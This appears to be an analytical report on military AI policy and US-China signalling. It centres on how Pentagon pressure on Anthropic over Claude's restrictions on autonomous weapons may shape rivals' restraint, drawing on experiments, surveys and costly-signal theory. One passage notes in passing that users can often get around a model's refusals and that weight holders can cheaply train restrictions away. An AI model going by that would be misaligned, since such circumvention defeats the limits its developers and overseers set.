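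The results people are likely to cite come from analyses the researchers ran afterwards, on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of what a player did next. Its coefficients in the two fullest statistical models were 0.607 and 0.640, so the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one. A player who would otherwise have chosen the unsafe option half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time. These coefficients apply to players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe themselves.

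Falling behind had a weaker effect than the study's title suggests. Among players who had just played safe against a safe opponent, each step further behind went with more unsafe choices. The coefficient on a player's lead was barely significant in one of the two full models (−0.296, p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (−0.238, p = 0.113). Among players whose own last move had been unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed slightly. The evidence that the opponent's move influenced players is stronger.

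The correlation looks like a positive slope on the reaction curve, since players copied each other's recklessness in a game that rewarded the unsafe choice in every round. But Fernández Domingos and Han caution that it doesn't establish cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything the pair did before. Two players who both started recklessly would tend to continue that way, which alone could produce some of the correlation. An analysis chosen after seeing the data also needs a new experiment to confirm it.

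The players knew far more about each other than governments do. They saw the opponent's previous move, accumulated risk and position on the track, and they faced the next decision within moments. A defence ministry may wait years to find out whether a rival has removed a human from a targeting system, and may never be certain.

### Public support when rivals have the weapons

In a 2018 public opinion survey by West, cited in *Adopting AI* (2023), 30% of respondents supported developing AI for warfare. Support rose to 45% when respondents were asked to suppose that adversaries were developing similar weapons.

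Academic work on public attitudes toward autonomous weapons began with a dispute over what survey questions measure. In a 2013 survey, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed fully autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, then ran experiments in which he gave some respondents reasons the weapons might be needed, such as greater effectiveness or the protection of American troops, and support rose. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, but noted that he had used a convenience sample that did not represent the country. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected to adding context as a way to find out what the public really thinks.

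The objection matters less for the question of how rivals affect each other. Carpenter and Horowitz were arguing about the public conscience, which has a role in international law, and unprompted answers may well be the better guide to it. But a government that wants to drop a limit will talk to the public about the enemy's weapons, and experiments with such prompts show roughly how much it could sway opinion.

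A more recent experiment, reported in *AI on the Battlefield?*, tested the influence of other countries directly. Researchers surveyed 2,500 people in the United States and told some of them that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. Support for the weapons rose whether those countries were rivals or allies, so fear of an enemy can't be the whole explanation. Some respondents may have taken other countries' programmes as a sign that the weapons are acceptable, or simply not wanted their own country to be left out. Competition did not reduce support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, so people can want both the weapons and an agreement to restrain them, as one would expect in a stag hunt.

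Most of this evidence is American, but *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference to support. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did affect support, in similar ways across the four countries. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the others. The experiment didn't vary which weapons the enemy had, so it doesn't contradict the American findings, but it does suggest that a threatening opponent is not enough by itself to change people's minds.

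Some opposition to autonomous weapons may not weaken at all, whatever a rival does. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, distinguish people who object to these weapons on moral grounds from those whose view depends on the results they expect. News about a rival should mainly affect the second group. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, and found a pattern consistent with this. People accepted many military uses of AI, but fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Principled opposition to letting machines kill mattered most for that use and much less for the others.

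Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who see AI as risky were slightly more in favour of its military use, although the researchers had expected them to oppose it. These respondents may regard AI as dangerous in an enemy's hands and so want their own side to have it, which would be the security dilemma at the level of individual opinion. Hawkish respondents were also more supportive, as were respondents in Europe who distrusted Russia. These are correlations, and they can't reflect the clash with Anthropic because the survey took place in January 2026, a month before Hegseth's ultimatum.

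### From respondents to governments

The experiments modestly support the idea that a side's restraint depends partly on its rival's. People take more risks after a rival has done so, and Americans grow more willing to build a weapon when they hear that others are building it. Officials who feel they are losing a race may react like the players in the laboratory. Officials also have to persuade others, and those who want looser rules can point to a rival's weapons, which seems to be an effective argument.

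An online study cannot reproduce the effects of institutions. A player can turn reckless with one click, whereas a defence ministry has to rewrite its doctrine, retrain units and buy different equipment. This inertia probably makes a state slower than a person to copy a rival. It also makes the response last longer, because a ministry will be reluctant to go back after buying the equipment. Generals and intelligence services also know more than survey respondents do, and their careers or budgets often depend on the decision.

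Public opinion also constrains some governments less than others. American voters can influence Congress, which is considering its own limits, but Chinese citizens have no comparable way to make the Communist Party keep or drop one. The higher support among Chinese respondents suggests that the public would not oppose Beijing loosening its rules, although respondents may also be repeating what they believe is the official position. Public approval in either country does not show that leaders want to act on it.

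These studies differ most from the events of 2026 in what people were reacting to. Laboratory participants saw an opponent make an unsafe move, and survey respondents read that other countries were developing the weapons. In 2026, people were instead reacting to a dispute between Washington and a supplier.

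## What does pressure on a company tell a rival government?

A rival deciding whether to keep its own limits has to judge how Washington will behave, and it can't rely on Washington's promises. A government that means to give up human control has good reason to promise the opposite until its weapons are ready. Theorists call a promise "cheap talk" if a government gives up nothing by making it. A "costly signal" is more convincing, because a government with other intentions would have too much to lose by sending it.

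Not all signals are intentional, as Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) point out in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief for the Georgetown University think tank CSET. The Pentagon did not punish Anthropic to send Beijing a message, but Beijing can still learn from the punishment. Such an act can even be better evidence than a speech aimed at a rival, because it wasn't staged for the rival. How much Beijing should conclude from it depends on what else could have led Washington to do the same thing.

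### Four kinds of costly signal

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can tie their own hands by making a public commitment, knowing that others will punish them only if they break it. Or they can sink costs by spending heavily at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. That money is gone whatever they do next, but bluffing leaders would have been less willing to spend it.

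In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noted that these two signals differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these distinctions gives two more kinds of signal. The sender bears installment costs in the future, whatever it does. When the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost, while guarding and maintaining the weapons and living with the risk of an accident are installment costs. The sender bears reducible costs now but can partly recover them by keeping its word. A state that builds bomb shelters gets some use from them if it goes to war, so the shelters make its threat to fight more believable.

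CSET's brief applies all four to AI, mostly with examples that are not specific to armed forces. Each has a military version:

| Signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Military AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public policy statement on autonomous weapons |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Test ranges for evaluating military AI |
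| Installment costs | Later | No | Years of verification of AI systems in service |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender recovers part by keeping its word | Models whose reasoning people can inspect, which repay the expense if commanders go on supervising them |

Quek also tested in experiments how credible each kind of signal is. All four improved credibility when the costs were high. When the costs were low, only reducible costs helped, and the other three did no better than a signal with no cost. This suggests that most public statements on military AI do little for credibility, because their costs are low. Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that 47 states had endorsed the political declaration on military AI that Washington launched in February 2023. A state that broke it would suffer some embarrassment and probably little else.

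A limit that a company writes into its contract could also constrain a government. If the Pentagon broke the terms, the company could withdraw its model and explain why in public. Duffy points out in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI has no other way to enforce its own agreement. Anthropic assumed it could withdraw too, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch smoothly to another supplier. Washington then made leaving very expensive for the company. A foreign analyst could reasonably conclude that such contracts had never bound the Pentagon tightly.

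### Why restraint is harder to signal than resolve

Most theory on costly signals concerns threats, where a state tries to show resolve, or willingness to fight. In reassurance, a state instead tries to show that its goals are compatible with its rival's. In terms of the earlier games, the rival wants to know whether Washington would prefer both sides to hold back (stag-hunt preferences) or the rival alone to hold back (prisoner's-dilemma preferences). *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) gives three reasons why reassurance is harder than showing resolve.

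A hostile state that is growing stronger has reason to behave well until nobody can stop it, so its good behaviour now is weak evidence of how it will behave later. American officials faced this problem with China in the early 2000s, when even a hostile China would have cooperated with the United States in order to keep growing. Threats don't have this problem, because a rising state that is ready to fight while it is weak will be even readier when it is strong. If American AI is improving quickly, Beijing has the same reason to doubt American restraint that Washington had to doubt Chinese cooperation.

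Honest states also have to sacrifice more to reassure a rival than to threaten one. Leaders who really will fight can stake their reputation on a threat because they never expect to back down. A state that really will hold back usually has to give up something useful, and if it forgoes weapons to reassure one rival, it also lacks them if another attacks. Public opinion also does less to make assurances credible. Voters tend to punish leaders who look weak, and Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. Few Americans seem likely to turn against a president for fielding a drone after telling Beijing the United States would not.

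Yoder's third reason, uncertainty about which issue is behind an act, fits the Anthropic dispute closely. A state with hostile aims will try to present its aggressive acts as being about an issue its rival doesn't much care about. The Pentagon says that it was defending its authority over suppliers. Both a restrained government and an unrestrained one would say that, so the explanation may well be true but isn't much use to an analyst in Beijing.

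Signs that a government lacks restraint are easier to believe than signs that it is restrained, since a government seldom gains by seeming less restrained than it is. There are exceptions. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* describes limiting other governments' fear as a normal aim of foreign policy on AI, except where a government wants to frighten them, as in deterrence. An administration that likes to look ruthless may also treat a supplier more aggressively than its weapons plans would suggest.

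### How far one punishment should change an estimate

Suppose a rival gives an 80% chance that Washington will restrain itself. It thinks that a restrained government would punish a company for its limits with probability 0.2, perhaps in a quarrel over authority, and that an unrestrained one would do so with probability 0.8. In 100 such cases, 80 governments are restrained and 16 of them punish the company. The other 20 are unrestrained, and 16 of those punish it too. After the punishment, the rival's estimate that Washington is restrained is therefore

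(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%

That is below the two-thirds that the stag hunt required, so the rival drops its limit.

A rival that began at 30% would fall to about 10%, but it was already below the threshold and had no reason to keep its limit. If both kinds of government were equally likely to punish the company, an estimate of 80% would stay at 80%, however harsh the punishment looked. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is four to one in this example. At that ratio, the punishment changes the decision only for rivals that began between 67% and 89%. A rival that began at 90% would fall to 69% and keep its limit.

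On the same numbers, Washington might also have gained by leaving Anthropic alone. A rival whose estimate began at 40% would have raised it to 73% on seeing the refusal go unpunished, enough to make restraint worthwhile. Pressure can therefore do harm by wasting a chance to reassure a rival, and nobody would notice because the rival would carry on as before. In practice the gain would probably have been smaller, because a quiet contract renewal attracts less attention abroad than a presidential ban.

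Later events are harder to add to the calculation. If Memorandum 11 was also four times as likely to come from an unrestrained government as from a restrained one, a rival that had already lowered its estimated chance of restraint to 50% would lower it again to 20%. But the same administration wrote the memorandum and punished Anthropic, and it wanted much the same thing from suppliers both times, so a rival that treated the two as independent would count some of the evidence twice.

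Different officials in a government notice different things. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* proposes that political leaders sometimes ignore costly signals in favour of less costly but more vivid information, while intelligence services concentrate on an adversary's military inventory. If so, a president's public attack on an AI company could alarm a foreign leader more than it alarms the intelligence analysts who track the president's drones.

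### When power or people change

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a much more extreme case, in which the United States is about to acquire AI so powerful that it could get its way on everything indefinitely. They doubt that this is technically possible, but a rival might attack first if it believed otherwise. They ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not "trample" them, meaning use such an advantage to threaten their survival.

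Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. The first, the *power shift* problem, is that a signal has to stay convincing after the United States has become far stronger, when sacrifices that look large today may seem trivial next to what it could gain. Sunk costs don't solve this problem, because an aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained one does. It will therefore make any sacrifice the restrained one would make, then wait until it is stronger. Public promises do a little better, and Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment in which the prospect of reputational damage made assurances credible. But other countries punish a broken promise by withholding future cooperation, which a dominant state might no longer need.

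The *type shift* problem is that a state's intentions can change. In standard models, each state has a fixed type, such as restrained or aggressive, but real governments replace their officials, and officials change their minds. Suppose a rival loses V if the United States tramples it and c if it starts a preventive war, where V is larger than c. If a restrained United States turns aggressive with probability p, the rival's expected loss from waiting is pV, so it waits only if p ≤ c/V. If being trampled is ten times as bad as the war, even a perfectly believable signal of present restraint won't prevent the war when p exceeds 10%.

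Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is very hard to demonstrate if the American advantage is certain, and more feasible if rivals are unsure about American capabilities and intentions. They recommend combining several measures because no single one is likely to be enough. The stakes are far smaller for human control over drones, so ordinary sacrifices should be more persuasive. Both problems still apply to a contract with an AI company.

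The shift in power would come from the models improving. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was that current systems are too unreliable, so if the Pentagon had accepted it in 2026, it would have given up weapons it could hardly use yet. A rival would have learned little about what the Pentagon would do with a reliable model in 2030.

Type shift, a change in whether the government is restrained, matters even more in a country that holds a presidential election every four years. If the rival is 80% sure the present government is restrained, but there is a 20% chance that a restrained government gives way to an unrestrained one before the weapons arrive, its estimate that the government will be restrained when they arrive is 64%. That is already below the threshold, even though nobody has punished a company. If an unrestrained government were just as likely to give way to a restrained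 one, the estimate would be 68%, just above the threshold. A rival that expects frequent changes should give less weight to any single administration, whether it seems restrained or unrestrained.

Recent American policy has given rivals reason to expect such changes. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, attributes much of the change in American policy on AI and nuclear weapons to the new administration of January 2025. The United States launched the 2023 declaration on military AI, but at a summit on the same subject in Spain in February 2026, it refused to sign a joint declaration, as did China and Russia, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The summit took place before Hegseth's ultimatum. A rival that had followed these events would probably have started well below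 80%.

Contract policy can change even faster than administrations do. The Pentagon could withdraw its lawful-use demand, a new defence secretary could reinstate it, and a company could abandon its limits to win back the business. Anyone planning weapons for the late 2030s therefore has little reason to give much weight to the terms of a software contract.

A state could reassure a rival more strongly by making the forbidden act impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, and one version is an AI model that refuses certain requests even from its operator. Claude's trained restrictions were a small, unplanned step in that direction, and the D.C. Circuit counted them as grounds for excluding Anthropic. Washington has thus discouraged the development of something that might one day reassure a rival. The immediate loss is small, because users can often get around a model's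 refusals, and anyone with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can cheaply train them away. A rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret model without the restrictions.

### What AlphaGo showed the Chinese military

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind was a civilian laboratory, based in London but American-owned. The PLA still took the match very seriously. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes high-level seminars and symposiums on the match, and PLA strategists who saw it as proof that AI could take on a central role in command decisions. Some expected combat to become too fast for human thought, which could make keeping people in the loop a liability.

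Xiao's 2025 dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to measure how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) reacted to DeepMind's AlphaGo. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which combines comparable cases to estimate what would have happened without the event, and found that AlphaGo's release led to a significant increase in PLA publications on military AI. Xiao's reading of the texts also supports the view that the PLA took DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American AI power. Patell and Guest draw on this work to argue that a rival may see close ties between a company and its government even where few exist.

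If Chinese officers assume that the American state can use whatever an American company can build, they would have seen Anthropic's refusal as a temporary obstacle that any American government, restrained or not, would remove. They would then think a restrained government nearly as likely to punish the company as an unrestrained one, so punishment would hardly change their estimate of American restraint. If they instead regard companies as independent, the refusal was a costly signal of Anthropic's own intentions. CSET's brief warns that firms' motives may differ from those of the state where they are based. Under either assumption, only Washington's willingness to tolerate the refusal could have been evidence of Washington's intentions.

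The AlphaGo evidence is about a company's capabilities, which are easier to attribute to a state than a company's refusals, because a government can buy or commandeer a capability but doesn't become more restrained when one of its suppliers is. The evidence is also a decade old, and a burst of articles in military journals may partly reflect what editors wanted that year. By 2026, analysts had seen an AI company take the US government to court, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that American companies are arms of the state.

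Chinese strategists also paid attention to official policy. *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, an essay in the journal *The Strategy Bridge*, traces early PLA thinking on AI partly to the PLA's close study of Pentagon programmes, including the Third Offset, a plan to preserve America's military lead through new technology. Strategists who studied those programmes so closely would probably know what Directive 3000.09 permits.

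Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop that doesn't exist. Anyone abroad who believed in it was overestimating American restraint, and coverage of the dispute may have corrected the mistake. If so, a rival would lower its estimate of American restraint even though Washington had not changed its rule.

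### Competing readings of the dispute

An article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation presents the dispute as a loss of restraint, in which the administration pushed Anthropic to remove the safeguards that kept a human in the loop. The severity of the penalty supports this reading, as does the choice of company, because Anthropic had refused the use that worries other governments most. But if the administration wanted to remove human control, we would also expect it to loosen its own directive, and no looser version had appeared by early December.

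Military urgency may better explain the pressure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a White House that wants to "aggressively adopt" AI and a Pentagon under orders to become an "AI-first" force, with China's military modernisation as part of the background. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of operation, and that fully autonomous weapons are an older concern. It also cites reports that US forces used Claude through a system called Maven in the war with Iran. A department in such a hurry might punish any supplier that caused delay or doubt, whatever the disputed clause said.

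If urgency would have led a restrained government to punish Anthropic with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, the rival's estimate that the American government is restrained falls only from 80% to 75%. But the rival has also learned that American AI may reach the battlefield sooner than it expected. It might loosen its own limits for that reason, as it would in the earlier model if better American weapons made its own restraint a greater disadvantage.

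Much of the evidence also points to disorder. Duffy notes that hours after the ban, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, so the Pentagon was fighting a war with a product it had just called a security risk. The Pentagon then made a deal with OpenAI, which said it had secured the protections Anthropic wanted and more. More than a week before the deadline, a senior defence official had told the news site Axios that the department would make sure Anthropic faced consequences. The contradictory statements in September also suggest disorder. If anger and confusion drove the decision, either kind of government might have made it, and a rival can learn little from it about plans for weapons.

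An analyst can give weight to more than one reading. Suppose a rival thinks lost restraint and disorder are equally plausible, and that in the disorder case either kind of government punishes the company with probability 0.5. The rival's estimate then falls from 80% to 68%, just above the threshold.

The most reassuring interpretation is that American checks on the president worked. In March, Drew (2026) argued in *Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump's DoD* that the company had a good chance of winning, and Judge Lin's ruling in August partly supported this view. Four senior senators from both parties had asked the two sides to keep talking. Institutions that can stop a president would also reduce the type shift problem, because they can make a limit outlast the administration that adopted it.

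But the checks have been weakest in military work, where a rival would care most, because the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon keep Claude out of it. Apart from the commerce secretary's friendly remarks, government officials have shown little public resistance, and Duffy reports that agencies announced they would stop using Anthropic's products. The courts were also deciding questions of retaliation and procurement, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would have protected a company's right to refuse without requiring the armed forces to keep a human in control.

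Urgency and the dispute over authority seem to best explain what happened. They account for both the wartime use of Claude and the Pentagon's acceptance of OpenAI's terms, which defer to the government's own rules. Restraint could plausibly be lost as a result, even if that was not the motive. Military planners abroad may act on that possibility because underestimating an enemy can be more dangerous than overestimating it.

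### The damage to American credibility

Duffy makes the broadest case that the dispute hurt the United States, arguing that every safety commitment in a military AI contract is only as reliable as the government's willingness to respect the contract and the company's rights, and that the Pentagon showed this willingness can disappear in an afternoon. Duffy calls the gap between what companies expected and what happened "an existential risk to America's international credibility", and thinks the gap will persist until democratic institutions close it. Duffy also notes the irony that Washington had not designated any Chinese AI company a supply-chain risk.

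Much of the concern is about commercial trust. Foreign customers may hesitate to depend on American AI if the government can cripple a supplier over a contract dispute, especially when Chinese companies offer capable models that anyone can download. A rival's general staff is more concerned with whether Washington would keep a promise about weapons. The Pentagon would say that it merely declined a supplier's terms and broke no promise to any foreign state. That argument is partly convincing, because a government can treat its suppliers harshly and still keep its treaties.

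The damage to arms control is probably more indirect. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes joint messages from the public and private sectors as a potentially powerful source of costly signals. If the White House pledged to keep humans in control of certain weapons, endorsements from the leading AI companies would once have made the pledge somewhat more credible, because the companies could object if the White House broke it. Since February 2026, a foreign government has had reason to suspect that a company endorsed such a pledge because it feared what would happen if it refused, and that the company would keep quiet if the White House broke the pledge.

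The dispute may also have made American threats more believable. The Pentagon accepted months of disruption to remove a model it was using in a war, which suggests it will make real sacrifices to get its way. A reputation for such resolve can help deter an attack, but it does nothing to persuade a rival that the United States will hold back when it could gain by going ahead.

Duffy wants Congress to repair the damage through hearings, stronger oversight and a law that stops officials from using supply-chain powers to retaliate. Those measures would mainly protect companies. A law limiting the weapons themselves would give a rival better evidence than any contract, because a president couldn't cancel it alone and the rival could see a vote to repeal it.

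## How do governments watch each other's military AI policies?

Governments have to piece together a rival's military AI policies from several sources, most of which are better evidence of what the rival's AI can do than of what the rival forbids. A rule that a person must approve each drone strike, for example, might be in a published directive, a secret order, a training manual or a software setting. Governments can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but photographs are little help in finding out whether such a rule exists.

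| Source | Evidence about capabilities | Evidence about limits |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and directives | Very little | The official rule, without the exceptions or how strictly officers apply it |
| Court files | Whatever the parties had to disclose | How a limit worked in one dispute |
| Procurement notices | What the armed forces want to buy | Sometimes, whether an operator must confirm a target |
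| Military newspapers and journals | What officers hope or fear AI will do | How officers argue about human control |
| Talks between think tanks | Very little | What each side means by its terms |
| Secret intelligence | Designs, tests and deployments | Internal orders and waivers, if anyone looks for them |

### What the open sources contain

Governments can most easily find each other's laws and directives. AGORA, the public database of AI policy documents, records who enacted a document and whether it applies mainly to the government or to companies. But a government can put few resources into carrying out a rule. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found a staffing shortage in the office responsible since 2022 for overseeing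 the military's responsible use of AI. By February 2026, that office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. A foreign analyst who read only the Pentagon's published principles would have overestimated the effort put into applying them.

Congressional hearings can reveal a policy change before it happens. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, cites a Senate hearing in May at which Emil Michael said that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". Trump ordered the update about two weeks later. It also notes a request to raise the budget of the Pentagon's working group on autonomy from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year. The request shows what the Pentagon wants to build, but it is only indirect evidence of the rules that will apply.

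The US House of Representatives adopted an amendment to the annual defence bill that would make the Pentagon release, as far as practicable, unclassified summaries of its twice-yearly reports on policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's list of amendments, *H.R. 8800*. The summaries would inform both the American public and the Chinese government, which might find them reassuring.

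Lawsuits can expose how a limit works in practice. The Anthropic litigation revealed that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for, which few people outside the Pentagon would otherwise have known. Such disclosures help Beijing far more than Washington, because a Chinese company is very unlikely to sue the PLA over a usage policy and have a court publish the result.

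Procurement notices describe what armed forces want, often before anyone has built it, so researchers outside China rely heavily on the PLA's notices. A notice that requires an operator to confirm the target is useful evidence of a limit, but if a notice omits this step, the requirement may still exist in doctrine. Some of the AI that matters most may also never appear in a weapons notice. Fudan University points out that the military can add a language model to its planning or intelligence software without buying it as a "weapon", though the model may influence which targets commanders see first.

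Officers debate in military newspapers and journals how far to trust machines. Their articles can show that an idea has become respectable, but they are not binding, and counting them measures attention better than policy. Outsiders also depend on translators. The US government has translated foreign broadcasts since 1941, and CSET publishes English versions of Chinese documents on AI. Translators cannot cover everything, and an essay predicting war at machine speed is more tempting to translate than a dull regulation about who confirms a target. Readers who rely only on translations may therefore think the PLA is keener on autonomy than it is.

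### Washington's instructions to its intelligence agencies

Secret intelligence is the source most likely to uncover an internal order or a waiver. Section 4(e) of Memorandum 11 requires the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, to "prioritize the collection and analysis" of intelligence on foreign AI. This includes technologies, their uses, and "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to American security, the economy or competitiveness. The Secretary of State must also develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies and partners where appropriate. Neither task has a deadline, although most of the surrounding tasks have deadlines of 90 or 120 days.

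Read literally, "pose a threat" clearly covers a Chinese decision to let drones fire without human approval, and it might cover a Chinese technical standard that shut out American firms. A Chinese rule that kept a human in control would threaten nobody, so it is not a priority. The agencies can still study such a rule, but if they mostly look for threats, they will report loosened limits more reliably than restraint. The president also asserts in the memorandum's preamble that competitors show little regard for human oversight. This tells analysts what to expect, and one who found the opposite would have to contradict the president. Sharing the findings with allied governments could spread a mistake or give those governments a chance to correct it.

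A House proposal would have gone further in tracking rivals' capabilities. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, asked for a "dedicated analytical cell" in the Pentagon to monitor the progress of China and other adversaries towards advanced military AI and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human experts in a wide range of fields). In the draft of 16 June, the cell would write classified assessments at least once a year and keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes, including their key people, suppliers and likely timelines. It would also look for weaknesses in rival systems that the United States could exploit.

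None of the cell's listed duties mentions a rival's rules on human control. A separate clause on training generals, admirals and senior civilians comes closest, since it covers adversaries' "doctrine" as well as their capabilities. An official who fills in a database of programmes and suppliers has no obvious place to record that a rival has kept a limit. The omission might not matter much in practice, because anyone assessing Chinese autonomous weapons would presumably ask whether a person supervises them.

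The House adopted Harrigan's amendment by voice vote in a package of dozens. It then passed the whole bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The Senate's own version never reached the floor, so negotiators worked from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Harrigan had proposed adding the cell to the title on research and development, but the contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows no section for it under that title. The negotiators may have dropped the cell or moved it elsewhere in the bill. Congress had not yet enacted either version.

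### How researchers in Shanghai read Memorandum 11

The clearest example of Chinese monitoring of US policy is Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Six researchers published it on 24 June, 19 days after Trump signed the memorandum. Its 33 references are all public pages in English, including White House documents, American newspapers, law firms' briefings and Anthropic's own statement.

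The six researchers noticed most of the parts of the memorandum that matter for limits on military AI. They saw that the order to revise Directive 3000.09 allows Washington to change its arrangements for human oversight, and that the classified annex would make the changes hard for outsiders to judge. They noted the intelligence tasks in section 4(e) and expected Washington to use the findings to label risks and mobilise its allies. They also saw a tension between the memorandum's instruction to agencies to drop uncooperative suppliers and its provision for waivers. They cited reports that the National Security Agency was still using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model good at finding software vulnerabilities.

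They followed commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in interpreting section 2(c), the clause about vendors. They linked the clause to the Anthropic dispute and thought it was meant to reduce suppliers' freedom to interrupt, degrade or modify a model during a mission. They concluded that AI companies have less and less room to keep their own red lines in national security contracts. This conclusion about company limits is sound, but they did not conclude that the United States had given up human control. They judged the memorandum's own red lines to be "more of a policy posture than a credible political commitment", partly because the text doesn't settle whether Congress, the courts or the executive has the authority to draw them.

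Their account also mentions the injunction that Anthropic won in March but leaves out the appeals court's refusal, two weeks later, to suspend the other designation. A reader in Beijing would have thought the company's legal position stronger than it was. The researchers also treated the Commerce Department's 12 June export-control order on Anthropic's newest models as a sign that the administration's dispute with the company would widen. The department had been worried about Chinese and Russian users, which was a different complaint from the Pentagon's, and by September the commerce secretary was saying that he trusted Anthropic.

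The Fudan analysis also relies on Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who contributed to the think tank's commentary, for the point that Memorandum 11 assigns responsibility much as Biden's policy did (Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). An American who reads the analysis to learn what China thinks is therefore partly reading a former American official's opinion. If the analysis and Horowitz agree, that is weak evidence that Chinese and American experts reached the same view independently.

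Researchers at Fudan University expect that one country's faster use of military and intelligence AI "is likely to prompt corresponding adjustments by others", with pressure to catch up. This forecast is the passage closest to the claim about rivals' limits, and it matches the positive slope in the arms-race models. But the researchers expect others to react to the speed of adoption. They don't say that the treatment of Anthropic will lead anyone to drop a limit, and "adjustments" could mean buying more AI, building defences or proposing new international rules. They give no evidence for the forecast, which supports their closing case for international governance.

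The researchers also have no military authority. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that controls the PLA, has its own staff and military research institutes, and a university's public analysis doesn't show what they advised. The English text is a version of a post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, so the analysis reaches both Chinese and foreign readers. The analysis is good evidence that well-informed people in China could see the pressure and distinguish it from a change in weapons policy, but much weaker evidence that anyone with authority over Chinese weapons drew the same distinction.

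### The dialogue between Tsinghua and Brookings

Some Chinese and American experts can ask each other what a policy means. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. Their work has produced three reports on terminology. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains five essays that draw on these talks. It was published after the two countries' presidents agreed in May to start a government dialogue on AI.

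The two governments often use the same words for different things. Memorandum 11 requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon could meet that definition without anyone approving its targets. Chinese statements also call for controllable AI, and usually list "under human control" as a separate requirement. An official who saw "controllable" in both countries' documents might mistakenly think the two governments had agreed on a limit.

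In the essay on military AI, Qi Haotian of Peking University describes Directive 3000.09 accurately. For China, Qi cites official statements, a governance initiative and a position paper, but no internal PLA rule. That may reflect limits on what a Chinese scholar can discuss in public, and it leaves American readers with little they can check.

Qi also writes that each rival often sees the other's new deployments as pressure and spends as much or more to catch up. Qi argues that this is worse than a security dilemma because both countries also want to use AI to change the balance in their favour. If so, better monitoring would remove some unnecessary fear but would not end the competition.

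The Tsinghua centre is closer to government than most universities are. It says it does research for Chinese ministries, and names those for foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. Its experts can probably bring an idea to a diplomat. It is less clear whether the idea would reach the officers who write targeting rules, because the centre does not name the defence ministry as a client.

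### Where monitoring fails

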